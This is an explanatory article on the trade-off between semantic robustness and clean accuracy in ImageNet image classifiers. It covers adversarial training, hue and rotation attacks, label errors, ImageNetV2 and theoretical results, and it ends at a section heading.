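# Training image classifiers for semantic robustness without losing clean accuracy on ImageNet

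## What clean accuracy and semantic robustness measure

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pickup truck" or "lemon". Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly with its first guess. It is semantically robust if it still returns the right label after a meaningful change to the picture that leaves the object what it was, such as new paint, another pose or evening light. Engineers can train for this by feeding the classifier altered pictures, but this often lowers clean accuracy. It is hard to settle how far clean accuracy falls and whether it must, partly because researchers differ in how they measure both accuracy and robustness.

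A computer stores a photograph of a pickup truck as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 numbers. In a pixel-bounded perturbation, an attacker moves each number up or down by no more than a fixed limit, usually 4 on ImageNet, in a pattern computed to mislead a particular classifier. The photograph looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier may now label it "speedboat".

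Repainting the truck green changes a red pixel from (200, 30, 30) to (30, 200, 30), so two of its three values move by 170 steps, more than forty times that limit. People would easily see the difference but still call the object a pickup truck, which makes the repainting a semantic perturbation.

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes an attack that changes a picture's colours. The attack converts the picture to coordinates that separate hue (the position on the colour wheel) and saturation (colourfulness) from brightness. It then shifts the hue of every pixel by one random amount and the saturation by another, and leaves brightness unchanged. It tries up to 1,000 such shifts per picture, starting with small changes of saturation, and stops at the first that changes the classifier's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the attack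 cut the accuracy of an ordinary network called VGG16 from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand tiny changes to pixels did hardly better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%.

### The ImageNet validation set

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In its standard version it has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, the figures that *Iwin Transformer* (2025) gives, which comes to 50 validation images per class. As Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, most papers both develop and test their models on the validation set. Clean accuracy on it is

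$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's first guess for image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the label on file, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With $N=50{,}000$, one percentage point is 500 images.

The usual reference point is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, which scores 76.13% with ordinary training. That figure comes from the list of standard models in *MAPS* (2026), where scores range from 56.5% for AlexNet to 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base. The best networks trained only on ImageNet's own training images do slightly better than ConvNeXt-Base, and *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0%. Higher scores have required extra data. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports 91.1% after fine-tuning a model already trained on images paired with text. *OmniVec*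 (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) reports 92.4% for a network that also trains on video, sound and text. The highest published figure appears to be 93.6%, from *OmniVec2* (Srivastava, 2024), again after fine-tuning, though the same paper gives 89.3% for another experiment.

Because of this spread, the clean accuracy that robust training appears to lose depends on the baseline. A robustly trained network that scored 74% would be two points below an ordinary ResNet-50, ten below ConvNeXt-Base and almost twenty below the record. Only a comparison with a vanilla model that has the same architecture and a comparable training recipe isolates the effect of robust training.

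### Perturbation sets and adversarial training

Robustness is always robustness against something. The perturbation set $S(x)$ of an image $x$ contains every altered version that an attacker or a test may use. For pixel-bounded changes it is

$$S(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\},$$

where the norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number and $\varepsilon=4/255$ once the pixel values run from 0 to 1. For semantic changes it usually has the form

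$$S(x)=\{T_\theta(x) : \theta\in\Theta\},$$

where $T$ is a transformation, $\theta$ its settings and $\Theta$ the permitted range of settings. For the repainted truck, $\theta$ is a pair of numbers, the shift in hue and the shift in saturation.

Hosseini and Poovendran use a much wider definition, in which a semantic adversarial example is any image that the classifier gets wrong but people still recognise as the original object. Human judgement can't be written as a function, so each experiment instead uses a family of transformations that its designers believe preserve the label, and the result holds for that family. That belief can be wrong even for hue shifts, because ImageNet has separate classes for lemons and oranges, and a modest shift can make one look more like the other.

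Ordinary training looks for the weights $w$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training images small:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;x_i,y_i).$$

The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a bad answer, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 90% costs about 0.1, a probability of 10% about 2.3. Adversarial training keeps the average but replaces each image with the member of its perturbation set on which the network currently does worst:

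$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(w;x',y_i).$$

An image's perturbation set includes the unaltered image, so the worst-case loss is never smaller than the ordinary loss, and a network with zero adversarial loss would also have zero ordinary loss. In practice, adversarial loss stays well above zero, and adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, as *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) documents.

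Finding the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, which is used here to increase the loss despite its name. The program starts at the image or at a random point near it. In each round, it computes whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, using the same calculus that training applies to the weights. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and projects any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. After perhaps ten rounds, it trains the network on the resulting picture. Each round takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten rounds takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

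For a semantic set, the search can run over the settings $\theta$ in the same way if the transformation is differentiable. With only two settings, random draws like those of Hosseini and Poovendran are enough. Neither search is guaranteed to find the worst member of the set, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

### Average-case and worst-case tests

Robust accuracy in the strict, worst-case sense is

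$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big].$$

A worst-case test counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels every member of its perturbation set correctly, and uses an optimised attack to look for a failure. An average-case test draws altered images at random or from a fixed list and measures how often the classifier is right.

The best-known average-case test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images, including random noise, blur, fog, snow and heavy JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The corruptions do not depend on the model under test. Papers often summarise the results as a "mean corruption error", which divides a model's errors by AlexNet's and so is not on the same scale as clean accuracy.

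The two kinds of test can give very different results, as the colour attack shows. A single random change of hue caused VGG16 to misclassify a little over 14% of images. When the attack had up to 1,000 tries per image, the network stayed correct on fewer than 6%. Both figures correctly describe its robustness to colour, but either one is of little use to a reader unless the paper names the procedure behind it.

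Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly labelled images that the model gets wrong after the attack. For VGG16 that is $(93.6-5.7)/93.6$, or about 94%. This measure can mislead here because it leaves out clean accuracy. For example, a model with 76% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate would have 38% robust accuracy, while a more heavily defended model with 60% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate would have 36%. The defended model would have the lower attack success rate but be less accurate on both altered and unaltered images.

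Hosseini and Poovendran also trained a VGG16 on both original and randomly recoloured images. Its accuracy was 69.1% under the 1,000-try attack and 89.9% on clean images, which is 3.7 points below the ordinary VGG16's clean accuracy. They did not train the ordinary network themselves, so some of the gap may reflect other differences in training rather than the recolouring.

### Three meanings of "semantic"

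Researchers use the word "semantic" for three different things. Often they mean simple transformations with a few parameters, such as a hue shift, a brightness change or a rotation. A person can check at a glance that the label still applies, and a program can search the full range of parameter values fairly thoroughly.

Others mean simulated weather and similar overlays, where a program draws snow, fog or another pattern over the photograph. At high strength, these can hide the object. They can also make the image unlike anything the network was trained on, since ImageNet contains few photographs of falling snow, as Recht and colleagues observe.

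In a third group of papers, an image generator, itself a neural network, edits the picture or creates a new one. Generators can alter pose, texture or the details of an object, which no short formula covers. They can also alter the object's class, which is why Hosseini and Poovendran excluded an earlier generator-based attack from their definition. If the generator turns the pickup into a minivan, a classifier that predicts "minivan" is marked wrong, and the measured robust accuracy is too low.

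There is little reason to expect a result for one of these meanings to carry over to another. Hosseini and Poovendran thought that their network with colour training would probably remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

### Sampling error

The 50,000 validation images are a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ images the standard error is

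$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 76% accuracy on the full validation set, the standard error is 0.19 points, so a 95% interval extends a little under 0.4 points either way. Recht and colleagues give an interval of that width for ResNet-152, 77.9% to 78.7% around a score of 78.3%. Strong attacks are slow, so many robustness papers evaluate on a few thousand images. On 3,000 images, the standard error is 0.8 points at 76% and 0.9 points near 50%, where robust accuracies often lie. A 95% interval then extends about 1.5 to 1.8 points either way, which is more than many of the differences that papers report.

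Comparisons between two models on the same images are more precise than this suggests, because only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If those make up 10% of the images and one model leads by a point, the standard error of the lead is about 0.14 points on 50,000 images and 0.58 on 3,000. So a one-point loss of clean accuracy is well established on the full set but doubtful on the small sample. None of these figures includes the variation between training runs, which a researcher can measure only by training the same network several times.

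### Wrong labels

More images would reduce the sampling error but would not correct wrong labels. The newest full audit is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026). Seven trained annotators, with suggestions from several models, drew a box around every readily noticeable object in all 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier". Others take an expert to identify. One image labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a near-identical American snake, which the annotators confirmed by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

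The error rate is uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gets 11.1% from the same audit by excluding images the annotators were unsure about. An older relabelling, in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer et al., 2020), gives 15.7%. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports earlier estimates of 6% for the whole set and 12% for a group of mostly wild-animal classes. Relabelling single images cannot fix some other problems. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov et al., 2024) lists overlapping classes (such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses"), duplicate images, and a mismatch between training and validation images.

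If 12% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that only named objects actually in the picture could score at most about 88%. The best models score above 90%, which they can do only by reproducing some of the wrong labels, presumably because the training labels contain the same mistakes. Even ResNet-50 does this. It misses about a quarter of the validation images, and Guo finds that 28% of those, or about 7% of the whole set, are mislabelled. On the remaining mislabelled images, about 4% of the set, the network's answer matched the wrong label and counted as correct.

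Volkov and colleagues found a related pattern when they rescored models on the images that contain a valid class, accepting any valid label. The multimodal language model GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02, a vision network trained with ImageNet's labels, gained 0.05.

Label errors partly cancel when a robust model is compared with its vanilla baseline, because both are scored against the same labels. They may not cancel entirely, because robust training could make a network follow ImageNet's labelling habits less closely. The network would then lose clean accuracy without becoming worse at recognising objects. Reporting accuracy on corrected labels next to the original number, as Guo recommends, would be an easy way to check for this.

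Test sets made up of images that models get wrong are more vulnerable to label errors. Of the validation images that all 66 classifiers in Guo's main group got wrong, 61% have a wrong label. Careful selection by people afterwards seems to help. For ImageNet-A, annotators picked clear pictures of single objects from web photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers had misclassified. A blind check found wrong labels on 10% of its images, a share no higher than ImageNet's.

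### A fresh test set: ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs, to test whether years of tuning on the same 50,000 images had made models fit those images in particular. They drew candidates from the same website (Flickr) and a similar period, and asked paid workers to judge them under instructions close to the original ones. They then matched the new images to the old by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image shows its class.

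Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The scores lie close to a straight line,

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}}=1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}-20.2\%,$$

which takes a model from 76.1% to about 64.3%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the slope above 1 means that a point gained on the old set brought slightly more than a point on the new one. Overfitting of the kind one would fear produces the reverse, with later gains fading on new images. So the validation set remains a fair instrument for comparing models, while the level of the score depends heavily on which photographs are in it.

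Clean accuracy depends heavily on how the test images are selected. Recht and colleagues built versions of a new ImageNet test set that differed only in the selection rule. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original validation set when they used the images that workers selected most often, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the original set's selection frequencies. Both versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same pool of candidates.

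Later work has attributed much of the drop to causes other than the models. Engstrom and colleagues traced most of it to a statistical bias in the matching, leaving 3.6 points unexplained. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, point to images with several valid labels, which are more common in the new set. For an image with three valid labels, for example, they compared the model's top three guesses with all three labels. This scoring narrowed the gap substantially across 315 models.

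Recht and colleagues also ran one small test of whether robust training helps on a fresh sample. On their new version of CIFAR-10, a network trained against pixel-bounded changes fell almost exactly on the line through the ordinary models. They left networks trained against rotations or colour changes to future work.

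## A proof that robustness can cost accuracy, and when it applies

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but a better training method, a larger network or more photographs might recover the loss. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a simple classification problem in which none of these would help, because no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The proof is correct, but researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble this problem. The answer depends on which changes to an image the classifier has to withstand.

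### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Each example in the problem has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ numbers, called features, that take the place of pixels. The first feature agrees with the label with probability $p$. The other $d$ features are weak. Each follows a bell curve with variance 1, whose mean lies a small distance $\eta$ from zero on the label's side:

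$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

Suppose $p=0.95$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d$. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03, and the sign of any one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all the weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the first feature.

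An attacker can now change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.06 here. If the label is $+1$, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.03 to $-0.03$. The average of the weak features is then centered three standard deviations below zero, so the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to 0.13%. The attack can't flip the sign of the first feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points in this problem.

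The size of the attack matters a great deal. If the attacker could move each feature by only $\eta/2$, the averaging classifier would still be right 93.3% of the time.

### The theorem

One might hope that some cleverer combination of the features would do well on both counts. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none does. Against an attack of size $2\eta$ or more,

$$\text{clean accuracy}\ge 1-\delta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

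For $p=0.95$ the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%. A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it, so the bound can't be improved there.

The proof rests on one observation. After the attack, the weak features of a $+1$ example look exactly like those of an ordinary $-1$ example, and only the first feature stays as it was. So an attacked $+1$ example whose first feature is right is indistinguishable from an unattacked $-1$ example whose first feature is wrong. Any classifier that gets one of them right gets the other wrong. Write $e_{\text{right}}$ for the classifier's error rate on unattacked examples whose first feature is right, and $e_{\text{wrong}}$ for its error rate on the others. Then

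$$\text{clean error}=p\,e_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,e_{\text{wrong}},$$

$$\text{accuracy under attack}=p\,e_{\text{wrong}}+(1-p)\,e_{\text{right}}.$$

With $p=0.95$, $e_{\text{wrong}}$ has a weight of 0.05 in the clean error and 0.95 in the accuracy under attack, 19 times as much. The weight of $e_{\text{right}}$ is smaller in the accuracy under attack than in the clean error. The accuracy under attack therefore can't exceed 19 times the clean error.

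The bound holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the probabilities, so more data would not help. With more examples, the link between the weak features and the label would be clearer, and ordinary training would rely on those features more. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for slightly stronger weak features, a standard linear classifier fitted to the whole distribution has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, the classifier does not use the weak features, and its clean and robust accuracy both become $p$.

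The theorem applies to one family of distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) keeps that limit, stating that "there are distributions where" robustness lowers accuracy. Bunzel describes the theorem as showing that the trade-off is inherent, but this follows for photographs only if they share the relevant properties of that family. Tsipras and colleagues said in their conference paper that an inherent tension "exists", then changed this to "may exist" in a revision later in 2019.

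"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" found some resemblance between real images and the data in its proof. A linear classifier trained in the ordinary way to tell handwritten 5s from 7s used many pixels that were only weakly correlated with the digit, and adversarial training removed the weight from those pixels. In larger networks, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits. With the full training sets, it lowered clean accuracy, including on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

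### Whether the attack changes the correct answer

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) objects that the attack in the theorem changes the true label. It counts an altered input as a valid adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable one under the data distribution. A typical attacked $+1$ example fails this condition. Its weak features favour $-1$ by a factor of $e^{18}$, about 66 million, and a first feature of $+1$ offsets this only by a factor of 19, so the odds are still more than three million to one for $-1$. A classifier that knew all the probabilities would predict $-1$, and this would count as an error in robust accuracy.

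Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their objection depends on their definition. If a label is the best guess from the picture, the attack has changed it. But if the label is a fact about the object, such as a bird's species, dyeing the feathers doesn't change it, even if the photograph becomes misleading. Semantic robustness usually concerns labels that are facts about the object, so the objection doesn't refute the theorem there. A classifier that has to recognise dyed birds may have to give up a useful cue.

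Their experiments support the narrower claim that changes within the natural variety of a class can improve clean accuracy. They wrote a program that produces the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they knew exactly how the program made each letter, they could search for letters that it might have produced and the network got wrong. Training on these letters raised clean accuracy, especially with few training images. Pixel-bounded attacks almost always produced images that the program could not have made, and networks trained against them needed 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

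No such program exists for handwritten characters or pictures of clothing, so Stutz and colleagues trained an image generator for each class. The benefit was still clear for the characters but largely disappeared for the clothing. When they used one generator for all classes, some altered characters crossed into another class, and training on them slightly lowered clean accuracy. All of these images were small and greyscale.

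### How far apart real classes lie

In the theorem's problem, the two classes overlap because bell curves extend indefinitely in both directions. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured whether real images of different classes come close enough for an attack to confuse them. For each image, they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images, the closest pair of differently labeled training images in Restricted ImageNet was 0.180 apart, while the usual attack on that set changes each pixel value by at most 0.005. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair was 0.212 apart, and the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031.

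Such gaps guarantee that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Suppose that natural images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and that a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest natural image. An attack that moves a natural image by less than $r$ leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so clean and robust accuracy are both 100%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from the images.

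This rebuts the claim that tiny pixel changes can turn an image of one ImageNet class into another, at least for the broad classes tested. It is weaker evidence that anyone could train the classifier, which would need to know every natural image of every class. The distance can also be large between nearly identical images, since two photographs of the same lemon, taken a moment apart, could easily differ by 0.18 at one pixel. The wide gaps may mostly reflect how sparse photographs are among all possible grids of pixels. They don't protect against semantic changes either, since repainting the pickup truck changed its red and green values by 0.67.

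Yang and colleagues' training experiments give more evidence about where the losses come from. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of its clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, while an ordinary network scored 100% and 93.8%. The robust network was large enough to fit the data, but what it learned carried over badly to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, helped a little. Combined with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. These results are consistent with a shortage of data, but they don't rule out an unavoidable loss as well, because large networks can memorise training images under almost any distribution.

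### Losses from a shortage of data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how robust training can lower accuracy even when no conflict exists in principle. They consider only changes that leave the probability of every label the same:

$$P(y\mid x')=P(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every } x'\in S(x).$$

They also assume that some available classifier is perfectly accurate on both original and altered inputs. Training on altered examples can still reduce accuracy in this setting, even though each example is correctly labeled and rules out some wrong classifiers.

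A small case of their example shows why training on altered inputs can do harm. Each input is a list of three numbers, and the correct output is the first plus the third. The only training input is $(0,0,1)$, with output 1. An altered version, $(1,1,0)$, has the same correct output. The learner gives each number a weight, choosing the smallest weights that fit its data. From the original input alone, it learns the weights $(0,0,1)$ and wrongly ignores the first number. With the altered input added, it learns $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. It now gives some weight to the first number, but also to the second, which is irrelevant.

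This exchange increases the expected squared error on ordinary inputs if the second number varies much more than the first. For example, if the average square is 1 for the first number and 10 for the second, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough varied examples would determine all three weights and remove the error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an earlier example of the same effect with a staircase-shaped curve, where the harm also shrinks as training points are added.

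On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had seemingly found the opposite, with the gap appearing as training sets grew. The two findings may both fit a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite. In that analysis, the gap first widens with more data and later closes if attacks are weak, but never closes if attacks are strong enough to change the true answer. It is unknown whether more data would widen or narrow the gap at ImageNet's size of 1.28 million training images.

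Extra unlabeled images can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels the extra images, and a second network then trains robustly on these and the original ones. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the loss in noise-free linear problems. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training with 500,000 extra images raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Its clean accuracy was still 3.4 points below the usual baseline, an ordinary network that scored 95.2%. The gap was 4.6 points in the fairer comparison, where the ordinary network also used the extra images and scored 96.4%.

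Recent theory suggests that the outcome with unlimited data depends on the details of the problem. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a simplified network and data drawn from several bell curves, adversarial training leaves a fixed amount of excess clean error however much data is used, except in one special case. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes a more favourable result, in which adversarial training approaches one of the most accurate classifiers possible, the one with the shortest boundary between the classes, as the attack size shrinks to zero.

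### A different target for robust training

The condition that a change never affects the label probabilities is strict, and it can fail because many pictures are ambiguous. Suppose people would call a picture a lemon 90% of the time and an orange 10%, and a slightly altered version a lemon 60% of the time and an orange 40%. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to output 90% and 10% for both. If the altered version is itself a natural picture, the network is also trained to output 60% and 40% for both. No network can do both, and any compromise gives the wrong probabilities for each picture.

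Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame this conflict for much of the trade-off. Their replacement, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, asks the network to match the true probabilities of the altered picture:

$$\text{SCORE}=\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x')\,\|\,p_w(y\mid x')\big)\Big].$$

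Here $p$ stands for the true probabilities, $p_w$ for the network's, and KL for a standard measure of mismatch that is zero when the two agree. A network that always gives the true probabilities has a SCORE of zero, and no network can have higher clean accuracy. With unlimited data, then, minimizing SCORE also maximizes clean accuracy.

In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, however, a classifier with a SCORE of zero would predict $-1$ for attacked $+1$ examples, so its robust accuracy, which still counts $+1$ as correct, would stay near zero. Pang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the most probable label stays the same throughout the perturbation set, but that assumption fails in the theorem. Their definition removes conflicts over how confident a network should be, but it cannot restore a cue that an attacker has reversed.

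Nobody knows a photograph's true class probabilities, so in practice Pang and colleagues changed the training loss to a squared error, which they link to SCORE through bounds. On CIFAR-10 with a million generated training images, one version of their method reached 88.6% clean and 61.0% robust accuracy, compared with 86.0% and 60.7% for an earlier method with the same architecture. They don't report a baseline without robust training, but Raghunathan and colleagues trained one with the same architecture that reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues accept that a trade-off remains when data are limited.

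### Informative and uninformative changes

The same reasoning carries over to semantic changes. Split an image into its overall hue $h$ and everything else, $u$. A classifier that gives the same answer for every hue can use only $u$, so even with unlimited data it must lose at least

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_y P(y\mid u,h)\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[\max_y P(y\mid u)\Big]$$

of the clean accuracy that the best classifier could reach. The difference is zero if knowing the hue never improves the best guess, and positive if it sometimes does. In the theorem's problem the weak features play the part of the hue and the first feature is all that remains, which gives the loss of 4.9 points.

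Two equally common bird species might have the same shape but different colours, one blue and one yellow, with the usual colour clearly visible in 98% of photographs. A classifier that uses hue can be right 98% of the time, and one that ignores it only 50%. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the second classifier would get about 48 more of the pair's 100 images wrong, which would lower accuracy on the whole validation set by slightly less than 0.1 points. A loss of three points would take about 31 such pairs of classes. Real pairs usually differ in other ways too, so each would contribute less.

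A classifier can ignore an informative cue without losing accuracy if the other cues are enough to identify the class. Yellow paint is strong evidence for a school bus, one of ImageNet's classes, but a classifier may be able to recognise the bus by its shape alone. Similarly, if the first feature in the theorem were always right, a classifier could ignore the weak features and have perfect clean and robust accuracy. There is even less reason to expect a loss when the cue is no evidence for or against the label, as might be the case with the colour of a pickup truck.

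The permitted range of a change matters as much as its kind. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so if each can turn by up to 90 degrees, both can end up as the same sideways figure, and no classifier can label every version of both correctly. They remain distinguishable if turns are limited to 30 degrees. Similarly, the blue and yellow birds are on opposite sides of the colour wheel, so they remain distinguishable under hue shifts of up to 30 degrees, but shifts of 90 degrees can make them the same colour.

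*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) proves related limits in a general setting that includes rotation and scale. If the label depends statistically on some attribute, a network's internal description of the image may not be able to keep all the information about the label while removing all the information about the attribute. The limits hold for any training method and any amount of data.

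The evidence is more encouraging for changes that carry no information about the label. Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, while accuracy under the worst rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. The gain in clean accuracy amounts to only 40 test images, but there is no sign of a loss.

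Robustness training can still lower accuracy when the changes are uninformative, for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao and Montasser, 2022) shows that adding transformed images to the training set is not always the best way to learn. If the available classifiers can fit the natural images but not all the transformed ones, the best method has to treat the two differently. For example, a network might use capacity on pictures of purple lemons, which it will never be given outside training.

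Too much invariance also causes errors that don't always show up in ordinary robustness scores. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a digit classifier with a proven robust accuracy of 87% against pixel changes of up to 0.4. They altered digits by hand within that limit, and people saw a different digit in 88% of cases. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the altered images. Its robust accuracy counted the original label as correct even when the changes had turned the image into a different digit.

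### What researchers can test on ImageNet

Researchers can estimate how much a cue matters by training an ordinary network from scratch on images with the cue removed, for instance by randomizing each image's overall hue. The gap between its accuracy on similarly altered validation images and a standard model's clean accuracy would approximate the loss from giving up the cue, though it would include some effects of limited data. If robust training against hue shifts reduced accuracy by much more than this gap, missing colour information could not explain the rest.

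Researchers can also check which classes lose accuracy. A loss from missing hue should mainly affect classes that colour helps to separate, such as lemons and oranges, and barely affect classes that differ in shape. A loss from too little training data should affect classes more widely, and might shrink with more data if researchers repeated the comparison with a quarter, half and all of the training images. That trend could suggest what would happen with an even larger training set, but it can't establish the limit.

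Researchers can also test whether a change preserves the label by showing altered images to people. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit's label as changed only if at least 70% of their annotators agreed on a new one. On ImageNet the annotators would need to know the classes well, since few people can say whether a recoloured finch still belongs to its species. A formula can't replace the annotators, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure which always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

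Other premises cannot be tested. Pixel distances between images in the dataset are easy to compute, but nobody can measure how much classes overlap across all natural photographs, or list every weak cue that a network combines. Wrong labels complicate even the tests that are possible, since a subtle cue may predict an annotator's mistake as well as the object.

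## Training against rotation, shifting and changes of viewpoint

Tilting a photograph by a few degrees or shifting it slightly sideways hides almost no information about the object in it. If robustness reduced clean accuracy only when a change hides useful information, robustness to small rotations and shifts should reduce it very little. On ImageNet the loss can be small, but it depends heavily on how the altered training images are chosen.

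### Searching for the worst rotation

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate each ImageNet photograph by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it horizontally and vertically by up to 24 pixels, roughly a tenth of its width. Black pixels fill the gaps at the edges. Because three numbers describe each attack, a program can try a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical ones. The classifier passes only if it labels all 775 versions correctly.

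Gradient search, the standard method for pixel-bounded attacks, is poor at finding the rotations and shifts that cause errors. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 76.0% clean accuracy, and 63.4% when each image received one random rotation and shift. Two hundred steps of gradient search only lowered accuracy to 63.1%. Taking the worst of ten random changes lowered it to 47.8%, and searching the full grid of rotations and shifts lowered it to 31.4%. Testing this network with gradient search alone would therefore overstate its robust accuracy by more than 30 points.

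Gradient search can miss the rotation and shift that most increase the loss, because it climbs the nearest peak and stops there. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for single images, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. The angles that fool a network also don't form one continuous range, so it may misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and then misclassify it again as the angle increases.

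Rotation and shifting reduce accuracy sharply even when no corners of the image are cut off. In a second test, Engstrom and colleagues placed each photograph on a black canvas large enough to keep all of it in view. The accuracy of a network trained on these pictures still fell from 73.6% to 15.4% under the grid search.

### Random rotations and worst-of-ten training

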